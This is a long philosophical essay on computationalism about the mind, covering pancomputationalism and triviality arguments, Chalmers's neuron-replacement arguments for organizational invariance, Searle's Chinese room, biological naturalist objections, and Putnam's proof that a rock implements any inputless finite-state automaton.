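# Computationalism about the mind and the objection that everything computes

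## Computationalism and the claim that everything computes

Computationalism is a family of views in the philosophy of mind. Some computationalists hold that mental states are computational states, while others claim only that computation explains cognition, meaning capacities such as seeing, remembering and reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes computationalism as the main working hypothesis of cognitive science.

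Pancomputationalism is the view that every physical thing computes, including rocks and hurricanes. Most philosophers of mind treat it as a threat to computationalism. In its strongest form, the view is that every physical thing runs every program. A brick would then run the program for a mind just as a brain would, and we would learn nothing about brains from the claim that they compute. Whether the strongest form is true depends on what it takes for a physical thing to carry out a computation.

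### A machine with two states

Mathematicians define computations without mentioning matter. A finite-state automaton, about the simplest kind of computing machine, is an abstract machine with finitely many states and a table that gives the next state for each present state and, if there are inputs, each input. Suppose an automaton has two states, 0 and 1, and its table takes 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. Starting in 0, it runs 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. If we add a button, the table needs four lines, one for each pairing of a state with an input. Pressing the button switches the state, and not pressing it leaves the state unchanged. Many automata also produce outputs. The philosopher David Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, writes the general rule as (S, I) → (S′, O′), meaning that a machine in internal state S with input I moves to state S′ and gives output O′.

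A desk lamp with a push-button switch carries out the four-line table, because every line is true of the lamp when dark stands for 0 and lit for 1. Implementation is the relation between a physical system, such as the lamp, and the abstract computation it carries out. The mathematical theory of computation covers abstract computations in depth but not how physical systems carry them out, so philosophers have had to supply an account of implementation themselves.

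The most straightforward one is the simple mapping account, on which a system implements a computation whenever some mapping takes its actual states to the computation's states so that the transitions match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces it to papers that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published in the 1960s. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, spells it out in two clauses. A physical system P implements a computation M if and only if:

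1. There is a grouping of P's microscopic physical states into types, and a function f that takes each type to a state of M.
2. Under f, P's transitions mirror M's: whenever P is in a state of type p₁, where f(p₁) = m₁, and M's table leads from m₁ to m₂, P goes into a state of type p₂, where f(p₂) = m₂.

The account groups physical states because physical things have so many of them. A lamp is never in exactly the same microscopic condition twice, so "lit" has to cover an enormous number of conditions. But neither clause restricts which conditions may be grouped together. For example, a candle burns down from ten centimetres to seven. If we assign the heights 10 and 8 to the state 0, and the heights 9 and 7 to the state 1, the candle goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, and on the simple mapping account it has implemented the two-state automaton without a button. Nobody would treat "ten or eight centimetres"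 as a single condition of a candle without already having the automaton in mind, but the account allows it.

### Why anyone thinks the mind computes

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a theory of the brain as a computing device. They started from the recent finding that a typical neuron either sends a full signal or sends none, as Colombo and Piccinini describe in *The Computational Theory of Mind*. If we write 1 for a signal and 0 for no signal, and idealize a good deal, small circuits of neurons perform the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. McCulloch and Pitts conjectured, and Stephen Kleene later proved, that such circuits could also make up the control unit of a Turing machine, the abstract device Alan Turing defined in 1936, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table.

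Putnam brought the idea into philosophy. He noticed that a state of a Turing machine is defined by its place in the machine's table, meaning what leads to it and what it leads to. Mental states look similar. Injury causes pain, and pain causes wincing and a wish for it to stop. Functionalism is the view that its causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states make a mental state the state it is.

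To argue for it over the rival view that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, he appeals to multiple realizability. If pain were a certain kind of neural activity, then whatever felt pain would have to have that activity. But molluscs presumably have some of the same mental states as mammals, with very different brains, and a Martian made of silicon might have them with no neurons at all. So pain is not a kind of brain state. The mammal, the mollusc and the Martian could instead share an organization, which a machine table describes without specifying the material. Shared organization is a plausible explanation, but the argument doesn't prove it. The premise about other creatures is also open to dispute, and Colombo and Piccinini endorse the conclusion only on condition that multiple realizability in fact holds.

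Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only functionalism, and computationalism requires a further claim. Piccinini, in *The Mind as Neural Software?*, defines functionalism as the view that the mind is the functional organization of the brain, which something other than a brain could also have. Computationalism says that this organization is computational. Together they give computational functionalism, whose slogan is that the mind is the software of the brain. Either view can be held without the other. For example, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) points out that a functionalist may hold that the role of pain essentially involves hormones and the regulation of a living body, which is more than data processing.

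Jerry Fodor and Ned Block objected in 1972 that a machine of Putnam's kind has finitely many states, while a person can in principle think indefinitely many thoughts. They added that Putnam's states have no inner structure, so his theory cannot explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. From 1975 on, Fodor held that thinking is computation over sentences in an inner language, the language of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that a follower of Fodor can accept that mental processes are computations without accepting that functional role defines a belief or a desire.

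Computationalism was attractive because it does not tie minds to any particular material, but this also leaves it open to the objection that everything computes. If a mind requires only the right pattern of state transitions, then anything with that pattern has what a mind requires. On the simple mapping account, even a candle can have the pattern, because the account requires only that its physical states can be mapped onto the states of the computation.

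How much the claim that everything computes would damage computationalism depends on which of two theses one wants to defend. Chalmers calls them computational sufficiency and computational explanation. Computational sufficiency is the thesis that anything running the right computation thereby has a mind, or has a given mental state. Someone who expects a computer to have experiences one day because of the program it runs needs this thesis. Computational explanation is the thesis that the computations a system performs explain its cognitive capacities. A psychologist who explains depth perception by a calculation on the differences between the two eyes' images needs this second thesis, at least for that capacity, but need not believe that a chip running the same calculation sees anything.

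### Ways in which everything might compute

People often arrive at pancomputationalism, the view that everything computes, by wrongly inferring that a system computes because a computer can simulate it. Computers can simulate hurricanes, rivers and planetary systems, often very well. For a program to predict a storm's path, the computer running it must compute, but the storm only has to behave in a way that some calculation can track.

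Piccinini reconstructs the historical slide from "a computer could simulate it" to "it computes." In 1951 the mathematician John von Neumann wrongly credited McCulloch and Pitts with proving that a suitable network of idealized neurons can realize anything one can describe exhaustively and unambiguously. Since digital computers can simulate those networks, a reader who accepted this claim and was confident that science will one day describe everything could conclude that everything is computational at some level of description. By 1967 Putnam was writing that "everything is a Probabilistic Automaton" under some description. A probabilistic automaton is a machine whose table gives the probabilities of possible next states instead of one fixed next state.

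Other writers appealed to the Church-Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine can compute any function that a person could compute by following a definite procedure. Chandaria and colleagues observe that the thesis concerns mathematical functions and implies nothing about which processes in nature are computations. According to a much stronger physical version, a Turing machine could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain, as accurately as one likes. Even if that is true, it would not follow that the simulation preserves the organization on which mental states depend.

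Once simulation is set aside, three serious versions of the view remain. Unlimited pancomputationalism is the view that every sufficiently complex physical system performs every computation, or at least a vast number of unrelated ones. Ian Hinckfuss thought up an early example, a pail of water, which William Lycan discussed in print in 1981. So much goes on among the molecules in the pail that they might, by chance, briefly realize a human being's program. John Searle similarly claimed that his wall, under some description, runs the word processor WordStar.

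Searle held that computation is observer-relative, meaning that a thing computes only under an interpretation that someone supplies, and a determined enough interpreter can supply one for a wall. Putnam, who had by then turned against his own theory, reached a similar conclusion in 1988 with a proof that any ordinary object runs any finite-state automaton that has no inputs. The literature often conflates their reasons, but Putnam's argument relies on mathematical mappings, which exist whether or not anyone has thought of them, so the problem he raised would remain in a world without observers.

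Limited pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system performs some computation, and that objective facts about the system determine which. The usual argument for it is that a system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, and everything has some causal structure, so everything computes something. Chalmers, who holds this causal view of implementation, accepts the conclusion and holds that every physical system implements the one-state automaton and most implement the two-state cycle. Another argument appeals to information. If computing is the manipulation of representations, whatever carries information represents something, and every physical state carries information, then everything computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the claims about representation and about information both remain controversial.

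Ontic pancomputationalism is the view that the physical universe is fundamentally a computation. It comes from physics, where Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin proposed that space is a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule.

Under limited pancomputationalism, computational claims still have content because different things run different computations. The objection is that this view makes cognition unremarkable, since it is unclear what we learn by calling thought a computation if digestion is one too. Chalmers replies that a stomach does implement some computation, but a workstation running the same computation would not digest anything, so the computation is not what makes the process digestion. A process is cognitive, he holds, because of the computation it implements. This reply answers the objection only for someone who already accepts computational sufficiency. Piccinini likewise says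 that it makes a difference only to the extent that there is good evidence that computation suffices for a mind. Those who care only about explanation can answer more modestly that their explanations rest on the particular computation a system performs, and that the mere fact that it computes was never meant to explain anything.

### The triviality argument

Unlimited pancomputationalism is the more dangerous doctrine, because it feeds a triviality argument: an argument that implementation is so easy to satisfy that a statement about what a system computes conveys little or nothing. Curtis-Trudel divides the reasoning into two stages, one leading to unlimited pancomputationalism and one leading from it to triviality. In premises and conclusions it runs like this:

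1. A physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping satisfies the two clauses of the simple mapping account.
2. For any sufficiently complex physical system and any computation, some mapping satisfies them.
3. So every sufficiently complex physical system implements every computation.
4. If every such system implements every computation, then to say that a brain implements a particular one is to say little or nothing about the brain.
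5. So computational claims about the mind say little or nothing.

The case for premise 2 needs few assumptions about the world. Over any stretch of time a physical object has infinitely many microscopic states, so someone can always sort them into as many types as the computation has states. Let f match the types one to one with the computation's states, and let type s₁ lead to type s₂ exactly when the computation leads from f(s₁) to f(s₂). The two structures then have the same form by construction. But defining the transitions this way does not make a physical object, such as a candle, follow them. The argument also needs a grouping that fits what the object actually does, and Putnam's proof supplies one.

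Premise 4 rests on how explanations work. Suppose a laptop takes time proportional to n² to sort a list of n numbers. Curtis-Trudel suggests that this might be because it runs selection sort. With mergesort, the time would have grown only as n log n. But if statement 3 is true, the laptop also runs mergesort and every other sorting procedure, so running selection sort no longer explains why it is slow. Explanations that compare systems fail in the same way. Healthy people reach for a cup more accurately than people with certain brain injuries, but a calculation of depth cannot explain the difference if injured visual systems, and even walls, perform that calculation too.

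Statement 3 alone creates a different problem for computational sufficiency. If every brick runs every program, and running the right program suffices for a mind, then every brick has every mind that any program could produce. That conclusion is absurd, or close to it, rather than empty, so anyone who believes in sufficiency has to block the argument before it reaches statement 3.

Most replies deny premise 1, holding that implementation takes more than a mapping. Some require that each physical state cause the next, or that the system would also have made the right transitions in circumstances that never arose. Others require that the conditions grouped under one type resemble one another physically, which would rule out "ten or eight centimetres". Semantic accounts require that the states represent something, and mechanistic accounts require that computing be one of the system's functions,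 as pumping is a function of the heart. Several of these proposals are compatible with limited pancomputationalism. An objection to the semantic proposal, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that if programs get their meanings from observers, an observer can give meanings to a wall. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, adds that theories of implementation designed to block the universal result are still consistent with the weaker result that a single system could implement several different complex automata at once.

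Anyone who has granted premise 1 will find it hard to reject premise 2 outright, but they can narrow it. If an automaton's inputs and outputs must correspond to particular physical events, a rock no longer implements every automaton. Putnam himself claimed only that a system implements every automaton with matching pairs of inputs and outputs, though there are still infinitely many of these.

A smaller group of philosophers grants statement 3, at least for the sake of argument, and denies premise 4. Curtis-Trudel borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. The same pile of playing cards numbers fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs, and with enough ingenuity we could make it almost any number. Counting is still not trivial, because the question "how many cards?" has one right answer. Similarly, once the context has settled how to label a laptop's states, whether the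 laptop runs mergesort is a matter of fact.

Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, starts from scientific practice. Researchers begin with a creature that can do something, such as see the shape of a moving object, and ask what it might be computing that would explain its success. They don't start with a computation and look for objects that implement it. A rock has no such success to explain, so it doesn't matter much if some bizarre mapping applies to it. Anti-realists regard computational descriptions of the brain as useful models rather than literal truths. Colombo and Piccinini object that anti-realists must still explain why the models work so well.

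These are good defences of computational explanation, but they do much less to support computational sufficiency, the idea that a program can be enough for a mind. What a scientist wants to explain may depend on the context, but whether a creature is in pain presumably does not. If a rock really did implement the program for pain, that would be just as much of a problem for computational sufficiency even if nobody had a use for the fact. The triviality argument could therefore refute computational sufficiency without undermining the science of cognition.

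Assessing any particular case therefore requires specifying which groups of physical states map to which states of which machine. It also requires asking whether that mapping is fixed by an observer, the system's causal structure, its surroundings, or nothing at all. If the case does count against computationalism, it matters whether it counts against the claim that computation is sufficient for a mind, the claim that computation explains the mind, or both.

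## Replacing neurons with chips: does the right computation suffice for a mind?

The best-known argument for computational sufficiency uses a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips until no neurons remain. Each chip receives the same signals from its neighbours as the neuron it replaces and sends the same signals on. The person talks and acts as before throughout. If the person's experiences also stay the same, then the neurons mattered only for their pattern of interaction, and a computationalist can hope to describe that pattern as a computation. Philosophers had discussed such cases since at least 1980, and *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) turned them into two arguments for a general principle.

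### Organizational invariance

According to the principle of organizational invariance, any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences. We specify a functional organization by listing its components, the possible states of each, how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on those previous states. We don't specify what the components are made of. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, the level of single neurons is probably detailed enough. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since otherwise a sleeping twin would count as a duplicate of someone awake.

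Most properties depend on more than a system's organization, the pattern of causal interaction among its parts. An aeroplane parked on the ground can keep its organization, but it is no longer flying. A tube of toothpaste stops being one if somebody replaces the paste with peanut butter. Chalmers holds that mental properties depend only on organization, except where they also depend on the surroundings, as knowing that it is raining depends on the rain. He can rely on functionalism for belief, learning and perception, since it defines them by their causal roles, and a system that keeps the roles keeps these properties too. But no causal role seems to define how red looks or how a headache feels. The replacement arguments concern these felt qualities, which philosophers call qualia.

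Opponents of the principle describe two kinds of exception. In a case of absent qualia, a system has the same organization as a conscious being but no experience. Block's example is the population of China, organized so that each person does the work of a neuron. Many people find it absurd that such a system could have a headache. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange for 10¹¹ neurons to produce one, yet they do. In a case of inverted qualia, a duplicate with the same organization has experiences, but sees blue where the original sees red. Chalmers grants that both exceptions are conceivable and perhaps logically possible, but denies that the laws of nature in our world permit them.

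### Fading qualia

The first argument is a reductio of absent qualia:

1. Suppose absent qualia are naturally possible. Then there could be a robot with chips for neurons that shares a conscious person's organization and experiences nothing.
2. A series of intermediate systems connects the person to the robot. Each has slightly more silicon than the one before, and all share the same organization.
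3. Along the series, experience either vanishes at a single step or fades gradually.
4. It is implausible that experience vanishes at a single step. Swapping one neuron back and forth would then switch a whole field of experience on and off, and no known fundamental law contains such a jump.
5. If experience fades, then some system in the middle has only faint experiences. Because it shares the person's organization, it still says and judges that they are vivid.
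6. It is implausible that a rational, attentive and healthy being could be so wrong about its own experience.
7. So absent qualia are very probably not naturally possible.

Chalmers calls a system partway through the replacement Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms while seeing tepid pink, and complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only the mildest twinge.

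The argument resembles the old puzzle in which we remove grains from a heap one at a time and never reach a point where it stops being a heap. Unlike the puzzle, it doesn't depend on ignoring borderline cases. Chalmers allows a continuum of them and argues that the ones in the middle are implausible for a separate reason. A better objection is that people sometimes make enormous mistakes about their experience, as when some blind patients insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is impaired, while Joe reasons as well as anyone.

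Searle imagined the same surgery in 1992 from the patient's point of view. As the chips go in, you realize you are going blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice saying, "I see a red object in front of me." This patient makes no mistake about his experience, so step 6 doesn't apply. But his horror is a new mental state, and Chalmers asks where in the brain it could be. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did before the operation, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are supporting the new thoughts. This reply is convincing unless beliefs can change with no change in how anything in the brain works, and it returns an opponent to the case of Joe, who is mistaken about his own experience.

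Step 6 is harder to assess. Chalmers supports it with familiar cases, in which conscious beings whose minds are working well can usually judge their own experiences correctly. As people fall asleep, for example, their abilities fade along with their experience. But nobody has observed a person whose brain changed in material while its organization stayed fixed, so none of the familiar cases is like replacing neurons with chips.

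### Dancing qualia

Joe's predicament gives no help against inverted qualia, because a being halfway between seeing red and seeing blue might simply see purple and be wrong about nothing. The second argument covers inversion as well:

1. Suppose two systems with the same organization can have different experiences. A person sees red, and the person's silicon duplicate sees blue.
2. Mark off the series between them at ten per cent silicon, twenty per cent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to the difference between red and blue. So somewhere there are two neighbours that differ in at most a tenth of their makeup and have noticeably different experiences.
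3. Build a silicon copy of the circuit in which the neighbours differ. Install it in the more neural one, beside the original circuit, with a switch that determines which of the two drives the rest of the brain.
4. Flipping the switch turns the first neighbour into the second in every respect that matters. The experience therefore changes, say from red to blue.
5. The organization stays the same, so the subject says and judges nothing new. If someone flips the switch repeatedly, the colours dance back and forth and the subject carries on as usual.
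6. It is extremely implausible that someone rational and paying full attention could fail to notice this.
7. So the supposition is very probably false.

The switch has to replace only a small fraction of the brain. If it replaced half, an opponent could say that flipping it creates a new person, who would remember no change. Chalmers admits that a subject might miss an inversion between two nearly identical dark reds, or one at the unattended edge of vision. He also admits that the argument does not rule out that experience depends on a system's speed or on its distant past, but he thinks these possibilities are too arbitrary to be attractive.

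He suggests that somebody could in principle install the switch in him, and predicts that he would report a constant red and become even more convinced of the principle. But the experiment cannot test step 6. The two circuits have the same organization, so he would give the same report and be just as convinced whether or not the colour changed.

Another of his points supports the argument better. The molecules in our neurons change all the time while the neurons keep doing the same job. If experience depended on such details, our own qualia might be changing now without our noticing. This is a strong objection to the view that any physical difference might matter to experience. It is a weaker objection to the view that experience requires living cells, because a neuron remains a living cell through ordinary changes in its molecules.

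### From organization to computation

Even if both arguments succeed, their conclusion concerns causal organization. Chalmers gets from there to computational sufficiency as follows:

1. A system's mental properties depend only on its causal organization, leaving aside what the environment contributes.
2. Some computation specifies that organization completely, provided each part has only finitely many states that matter.
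3. Anything that implements this computation has the same causal organization.
4. So anything that implements it has the same mental properties.

For the second premise, Chalmers uses the combinatorial-state automaton, an abstract machine whose state is a list of components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. Quantities in a brain, such as voltages, may vary continuously, in which case no finite list of states can describe them exactly. Chalmers answers that neurons are noisy, so thought can't depend on the tenth decimal place. A machine with finitely many states might not do exactly what a particular brain did, but it would do something the brain could have done if the noise had been slightly different.

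The third premise is false on the simple mapping account, because that account allows a candle to implement the two-state automaton without sharing any mechanism with other things that implement it. The premise holds only if implementing a computation requires separate physical parts that act on one another as the automaton's components do, and would have done so from other starting states. A computationalist therefore needs a strict account of implementation both to avoid attributing minds to rocks and to move from a claim about chips to one about programs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) similarly holds that the triviality objection does not refute the view that consciousness depends on physically realized organization.

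A strict account also raises the question of whether an ordinary computer simulating a brain has the right organization. A skull full of chips has one device for every neuron, all working at once. The simulating computer instead stores the neurons' states in memory, and its processors update them by running a program. Chalmers holds that the simulation has the right organization too, because real circuits and voltages affect one another inside the machine. He argues for this in small steps, first imagining tiny people in place of the neurons. Each person then takes on the work of more than one neuron and keeps written records, until a single person maintains the whole pattern of interactions among marks on paper.

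Chandaria and colleagues treat a system's computations and its intrinsic causal structure as different levels of description, and theorists disagree about which level matters for consciousness. Someone who thinks it matters which physical parts directly affect which others can accept that the brain of chips is conscious but deny that the simulation is. The replacement arguments therefore support the claim that a silicon brain is conscious more directly than the claim that a program is.

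### The Chinese room

Searle had used a person manipulating marks on paper in 1980 to argue for the opposite conclusion. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules for combining them, and passes out answers that a native speaker would accept. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

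Searle later stated the reasoning as three premises and a conclusion. Programs are syntactic, meaning that they deal only with the shapes and order of symbols. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics, or meaning. Minds have semantics. Therefore, implementing a program is not sufficient for a mind. Chalmers objects that the first premise is about programs, while the conclusion is about implementing them. Although a program is a syntactic object, a computer running it is a physical system with causes and effects inside it.

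This is correct, but it doesn't refute Searle, who never denied that a machine could think. He holds that brains are such machines, and that any other thinking machine would need causal powers equivalent to a brain's. A program guarantees only a pattern of causes. The replacement arguments are about whether that pattern supplies all the causal power a mind needs, and the Chinese room does not address those arguments.

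The systems reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the slips of paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorized the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

Chalmers replies that two systems can occupy one skull without sharing their mental lives. If an ant crawled into the man's head, he would not have the ant's experiences. That seems enough to defeat Searle's answer, which depends on the man understanding whatever a system inside him understands. But the systems reply shows only that the man's failure to understand doesn't prove that the whole system fails to understand. Chalmers returns to the series that leads from neurons to one person with paper to give a positive reason for thinking that the whole system understands.

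Others have conceded that the sealed room understands nothing and proposed putting the program in a robot, with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, describe Searle's two answers to this robot reply. The first is that its proponents tacitly concede that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. The second is that the camera only sends more symbols into the room, which the man still handles without understanding them. The first answer works against anyone who uses the robot to defend the claim that computation suffices for a mind, since a link to the world is not part of a program. The second again relies on the assumption that if the man doesn't understand, nothing does.

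### Simulated storms and real sums

Searle also remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of a mind to think. Bishop and Nasuto generalize from this comparison that to instantiate a process is to be that very physical process. A storm consists of pressure gradients, convection and moving moisture, while a weather simulation consists of voltage patterns in silicon, which do not become weather however detailed the simulation is. They conclude that a simulated mind likewise only represents a mind.

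Yet simulating some things does reproduce them. A computer simulating a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 produces the actual sum, 42. A simulated thermostat connected to a real heater and thermometer controls the temperature of the room. Chalmers explains the difference by organizational invariance, which a property has if it depends only on how a system is organized. A simulation that copies only the organization can add, because adding requires no particular material, but it can't be a storm, because a storm requires air and water.

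Neither example settles the matter for minds, because we would first have to know whether experience is more like rain or more like addition. So neither the comparison with storms nor Bishop and Nasuto's criterion is an independent argument against the claim that the right computation suffices for a mind. If we required physical identity of adding machines, only one design could add. Bishop and Nasuto can answer that addition exists only in our descriptions of the voltages, and Alexander Lerchner argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that all symbolic computation similarly depends on a describer. Whether or not that is right, they still need a separate reason to think that consciousness requires one kind of physical process.

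### The biological alternative

Biological naturalists offer such reasons. They hold that consciousness depends on features of living things that a computation does not capture. They disagree about which features these are, and so about where the replacement arguments go wrong.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) ties consciousness to our nature as living organisms. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like. Someone with this kind of view would most naturally reject step 2 of the fading-qualia argument, the claim that a series of duplicates exists. If a neuron's contribution includes keeping itself and its neighbours alive, a chip that matches only its electrical signals has not duplicated it.

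Stopping at step 2 does not refute the principle of organizational invariance. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if no system without neurons, glia and the like could be conscious, because the laws of nature might let nothing else realize the required organization. Other materials certainly behave differently. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) remark in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* that a silicon duplicate of a human being would breathe out sand in air like ours.

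Bishop and Nasuto describe one complication in replacing a neuron with a chip. Cells run on the molecule ATP, which powers the pumps that keep a neuron ready to fire. Neurons also release ATP, and outside the cell it breaks down into adenosine, which mostly inhibits firing. A neuron's response therefore depends on its energy supply over time as well as on the signals it is currently receiving. But a sufficiently elaborate device could keep track of that history and release adenosine too. Chalmers's imagined chips already exchange chemicals with the cells around them. Facts like these make the replacement much harder to build, but they don't show that experience would disappear if somebody built it.

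Block's 2025 version avoids that reply. He holds that biology contributes something non-functional, so a device could do everything a neuron does and still lack something that matters. He can accept the whole series of replacements and say that the robot at the end is unconscious. But he then has to reject step 6 in both arguments, and allow that Joe is wrong about nearly everything he feels, or that an attentive person's colour experiences could switch back and forth without the person ever noticing. He could instead reject step 4 of the fading argument and say that experience vanishes all at once, but the switch in the dancing argument would still be a problem for him.

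Bishop and Nasuto likewise deny organizational invariance. They accept that two systems can share a causal profile, but argue that a system without metabolism would still lack what they call a real stake in its own future. On their view, things matter to an organism because it continually produces and repairs its own parts. They cite a robot that Nasuto and colleagues controlled with a culture of living rat neurons. The robot showed no sign of understanding, and they take this to show that living tissue is not enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. But the experiment doesn't favour their view over functionalism. A functionalist would have expected the same result, because the culture lacks both a rat's body and the organization of a rat's brain.

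They also draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that an organism is closed to efficient causation, meaning that its own activity produces and maintains each component of its metabolic network. Rosen's student Aloisius Louie proved that such closure is all or nothing. If consciousness requires it, then consciousness could end at a single replacement, and step 4 of the fading-qualia argument fails for a principled reason. But it is hard to say which replacement that would be. People with pacemakers depend on parts that their bodies neither make nor repair, yet are plainly alive and conscious. In Chalmers's story, the brain also stays connected to a body, whose liver and skin could keep metabolizing after the last neuron was replaced. Bishop and Nasuto would have to explain why the neurons in particular must belong to the living network.

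Campero and colleagues point out that someone might deny that computation determines consciousness and still think that a digital machine with the right hardware could be conscious. Searle, Seth, and Bishop and Nasuto all reject sufficiency but leave some room for artificial consciousness.

### Is the evidence for sufficiency circular?

In *The Meta-Problem of Computational Functionalism* (2026), N. Ganesh attacks the evidence that the right computation suffices for a mind. As Bishop and Nasuto report the argument, every being that we can confidently call conscious has both the relevant computation and the relevant kind of physical makeup, so these cases cannot show whether the computation alone is enough. Evidence from other materials would help, but people count a machine as conscious because it runs the right computation, relying on the Church-Turing thesis to carry the computation from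 one material to another. That judgment already assumes that computation suffices, so it cannot be evidence for it. Ganesh adds that because nobody can measure consciousness directly, careful inductive reasoning from such data would lead to computational functionalism whether or not it is true.

*Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) makes a related point about global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when it becomes available throughout a system. Experiments support the theory in organisms, but they cannot show whether a global workspace is sufficient for consciousness by itself or only as part of an organism.

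This is a sound criticism of anyone who offers such findings as proof that computation suffices. But if the data never separate computation from metabolism, they don't support the claim that metabolism is what matters either. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that defenders of machine consciousness must now provide better evidence, but their own theory needs better evidence too.

The charge of circularity doesn't apply to Chalmers, because he doesn't use labelled machines as data. The shortage of evidence does affect step 6 of his argument, however. He thinks a rational being could not be badly wrong about its experience because the conscious beings we know are generally right about theirs. But all of those beings have living brains, and we can't yet tell from observation whether their accuracy comes from their organization alone or requires living tissue. Chalmers can still say, correctly, that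 it would be very strange for someone's colours to come and go unnoticed because of the material in one circuit. But a biological naturalist can accept that this could happen without contradicting anything anyone has observed.

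## Putnam's rock: the proof that any object runs any simple automaton

If a silicon brain has a mind because of the program it runs, then on the simple mapping account Hinckfuss's pail of water might have a mind too. In the version Lycan reported in 1981, the water matches a human's program only by luck. In the version Shagrir describes, the pail has a person's functional organization if we categorize the water's states suitably.

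The example makes it seem likely that a suitable way of sorting the states exists, but it doesn't supply one. Putnam gave a method for constructing such mappings in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. The method applies to rocks as well as pails of water.

### Seven minutes of a rock

Putnam's theorem is that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, as sunlight affects a rock. He first proves this for automata that have no inputs or outputs and just step from one state to the next.

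The proof depends on the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, which holds that an open physical system is never in the same total state twice. A total state is the system's exact physical makeup. Putnam argues that every such system receives electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from some natural clock, so its own state keeps changing too. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, notes that signals from several sources might cancel out and let a system return to an earlier state. He accepts the principle anyway, because a proof that covered only systems that never repeat a state would still be a strong result.

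The construction has five steps:

1. Take the period from 12:00 to 12:07 and divide it into seven one-minute intervals.
2. Let s₁ be the collection of all the total states that the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. Define s₂ to s₇ in the same way for the other six minutes. Putnam calls these interval states.
3. Choose an automaton. Putnam's alternates between two states, A and B. If it starts in A, its first seven states are ABABABA.
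4. Group the interval states. Let the rock be in state a whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state b whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
5. Map a to A and b to B. Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's run exactly.

The noncyclical principle ensures that a and b don't overlap. If the rock could return to an earlier total state, the same state might occur in both the first minute and the second, and would then have to count as both A and B.

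Some critics object that Putnam's states vary with time. Chalmers replies that they have misread the proof, which uses clock times only to pick out collections of physical conditions. Similarly, the phrase "the people in this room at noon" picks out a group of people that is still the same group at one o'clock.

Putnam also wants to show that being in a *causes* the rock to go into b. He imagines a being with unlimited mathematical ability who knows that the rock is in a and what the physical conditions are at the rock's boundary at that moment. Putnam assumes that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous, so only one of the total states in a fits those boundary conditions. The being can work out which total state the rock is in and, given the laws of nature and the boundary conditions at later times, calculate that the rock will go into b.

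### The rock as a traffic light

The same method works for automata that do more than alternate. Consider a traffic light with four states. It normally goes from green to amber to red and back to green. After a power cut it comes on flashing, and from flashing it goes to red. If it starts at green and changes once a minute, its seven states are green, amber, red, green, amber, red, green. We can keep the same rock and the same interval states, and only group them differently:

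| State of the light | Next state | States of the rock that we map to it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Amber | s₁, s₄ or s₇ |
| Amber | Red | s₂ or s₅ |
| Red | Green | s₃ or s₆ |
| Flashing | Red | none |

At 12:03, for example, the rock leaves s₃ and enters s₄, so it goes from red to green, as the table requires. The run never reaches the flashing state, so the construction assigns no physical state to it.

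For any other automaton without inputs, we write out its run, pair each state in order with an interval, and group the intervals paired with the same state. A run of a million steps needs a million intervals, each 0.42 milliseconds long if they fill seven minutes. One grouping doesn't exclude another, so the rock implements both Putnam's automaton and the traffic light during the same seven minutes.

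Brains are open systems too, so the theorem also covers them. Shagrir points out that if the theorem is true, his own brain runs infinitely many programs at once, and if running the right program is enough to have a mind, he should have every possible mind.

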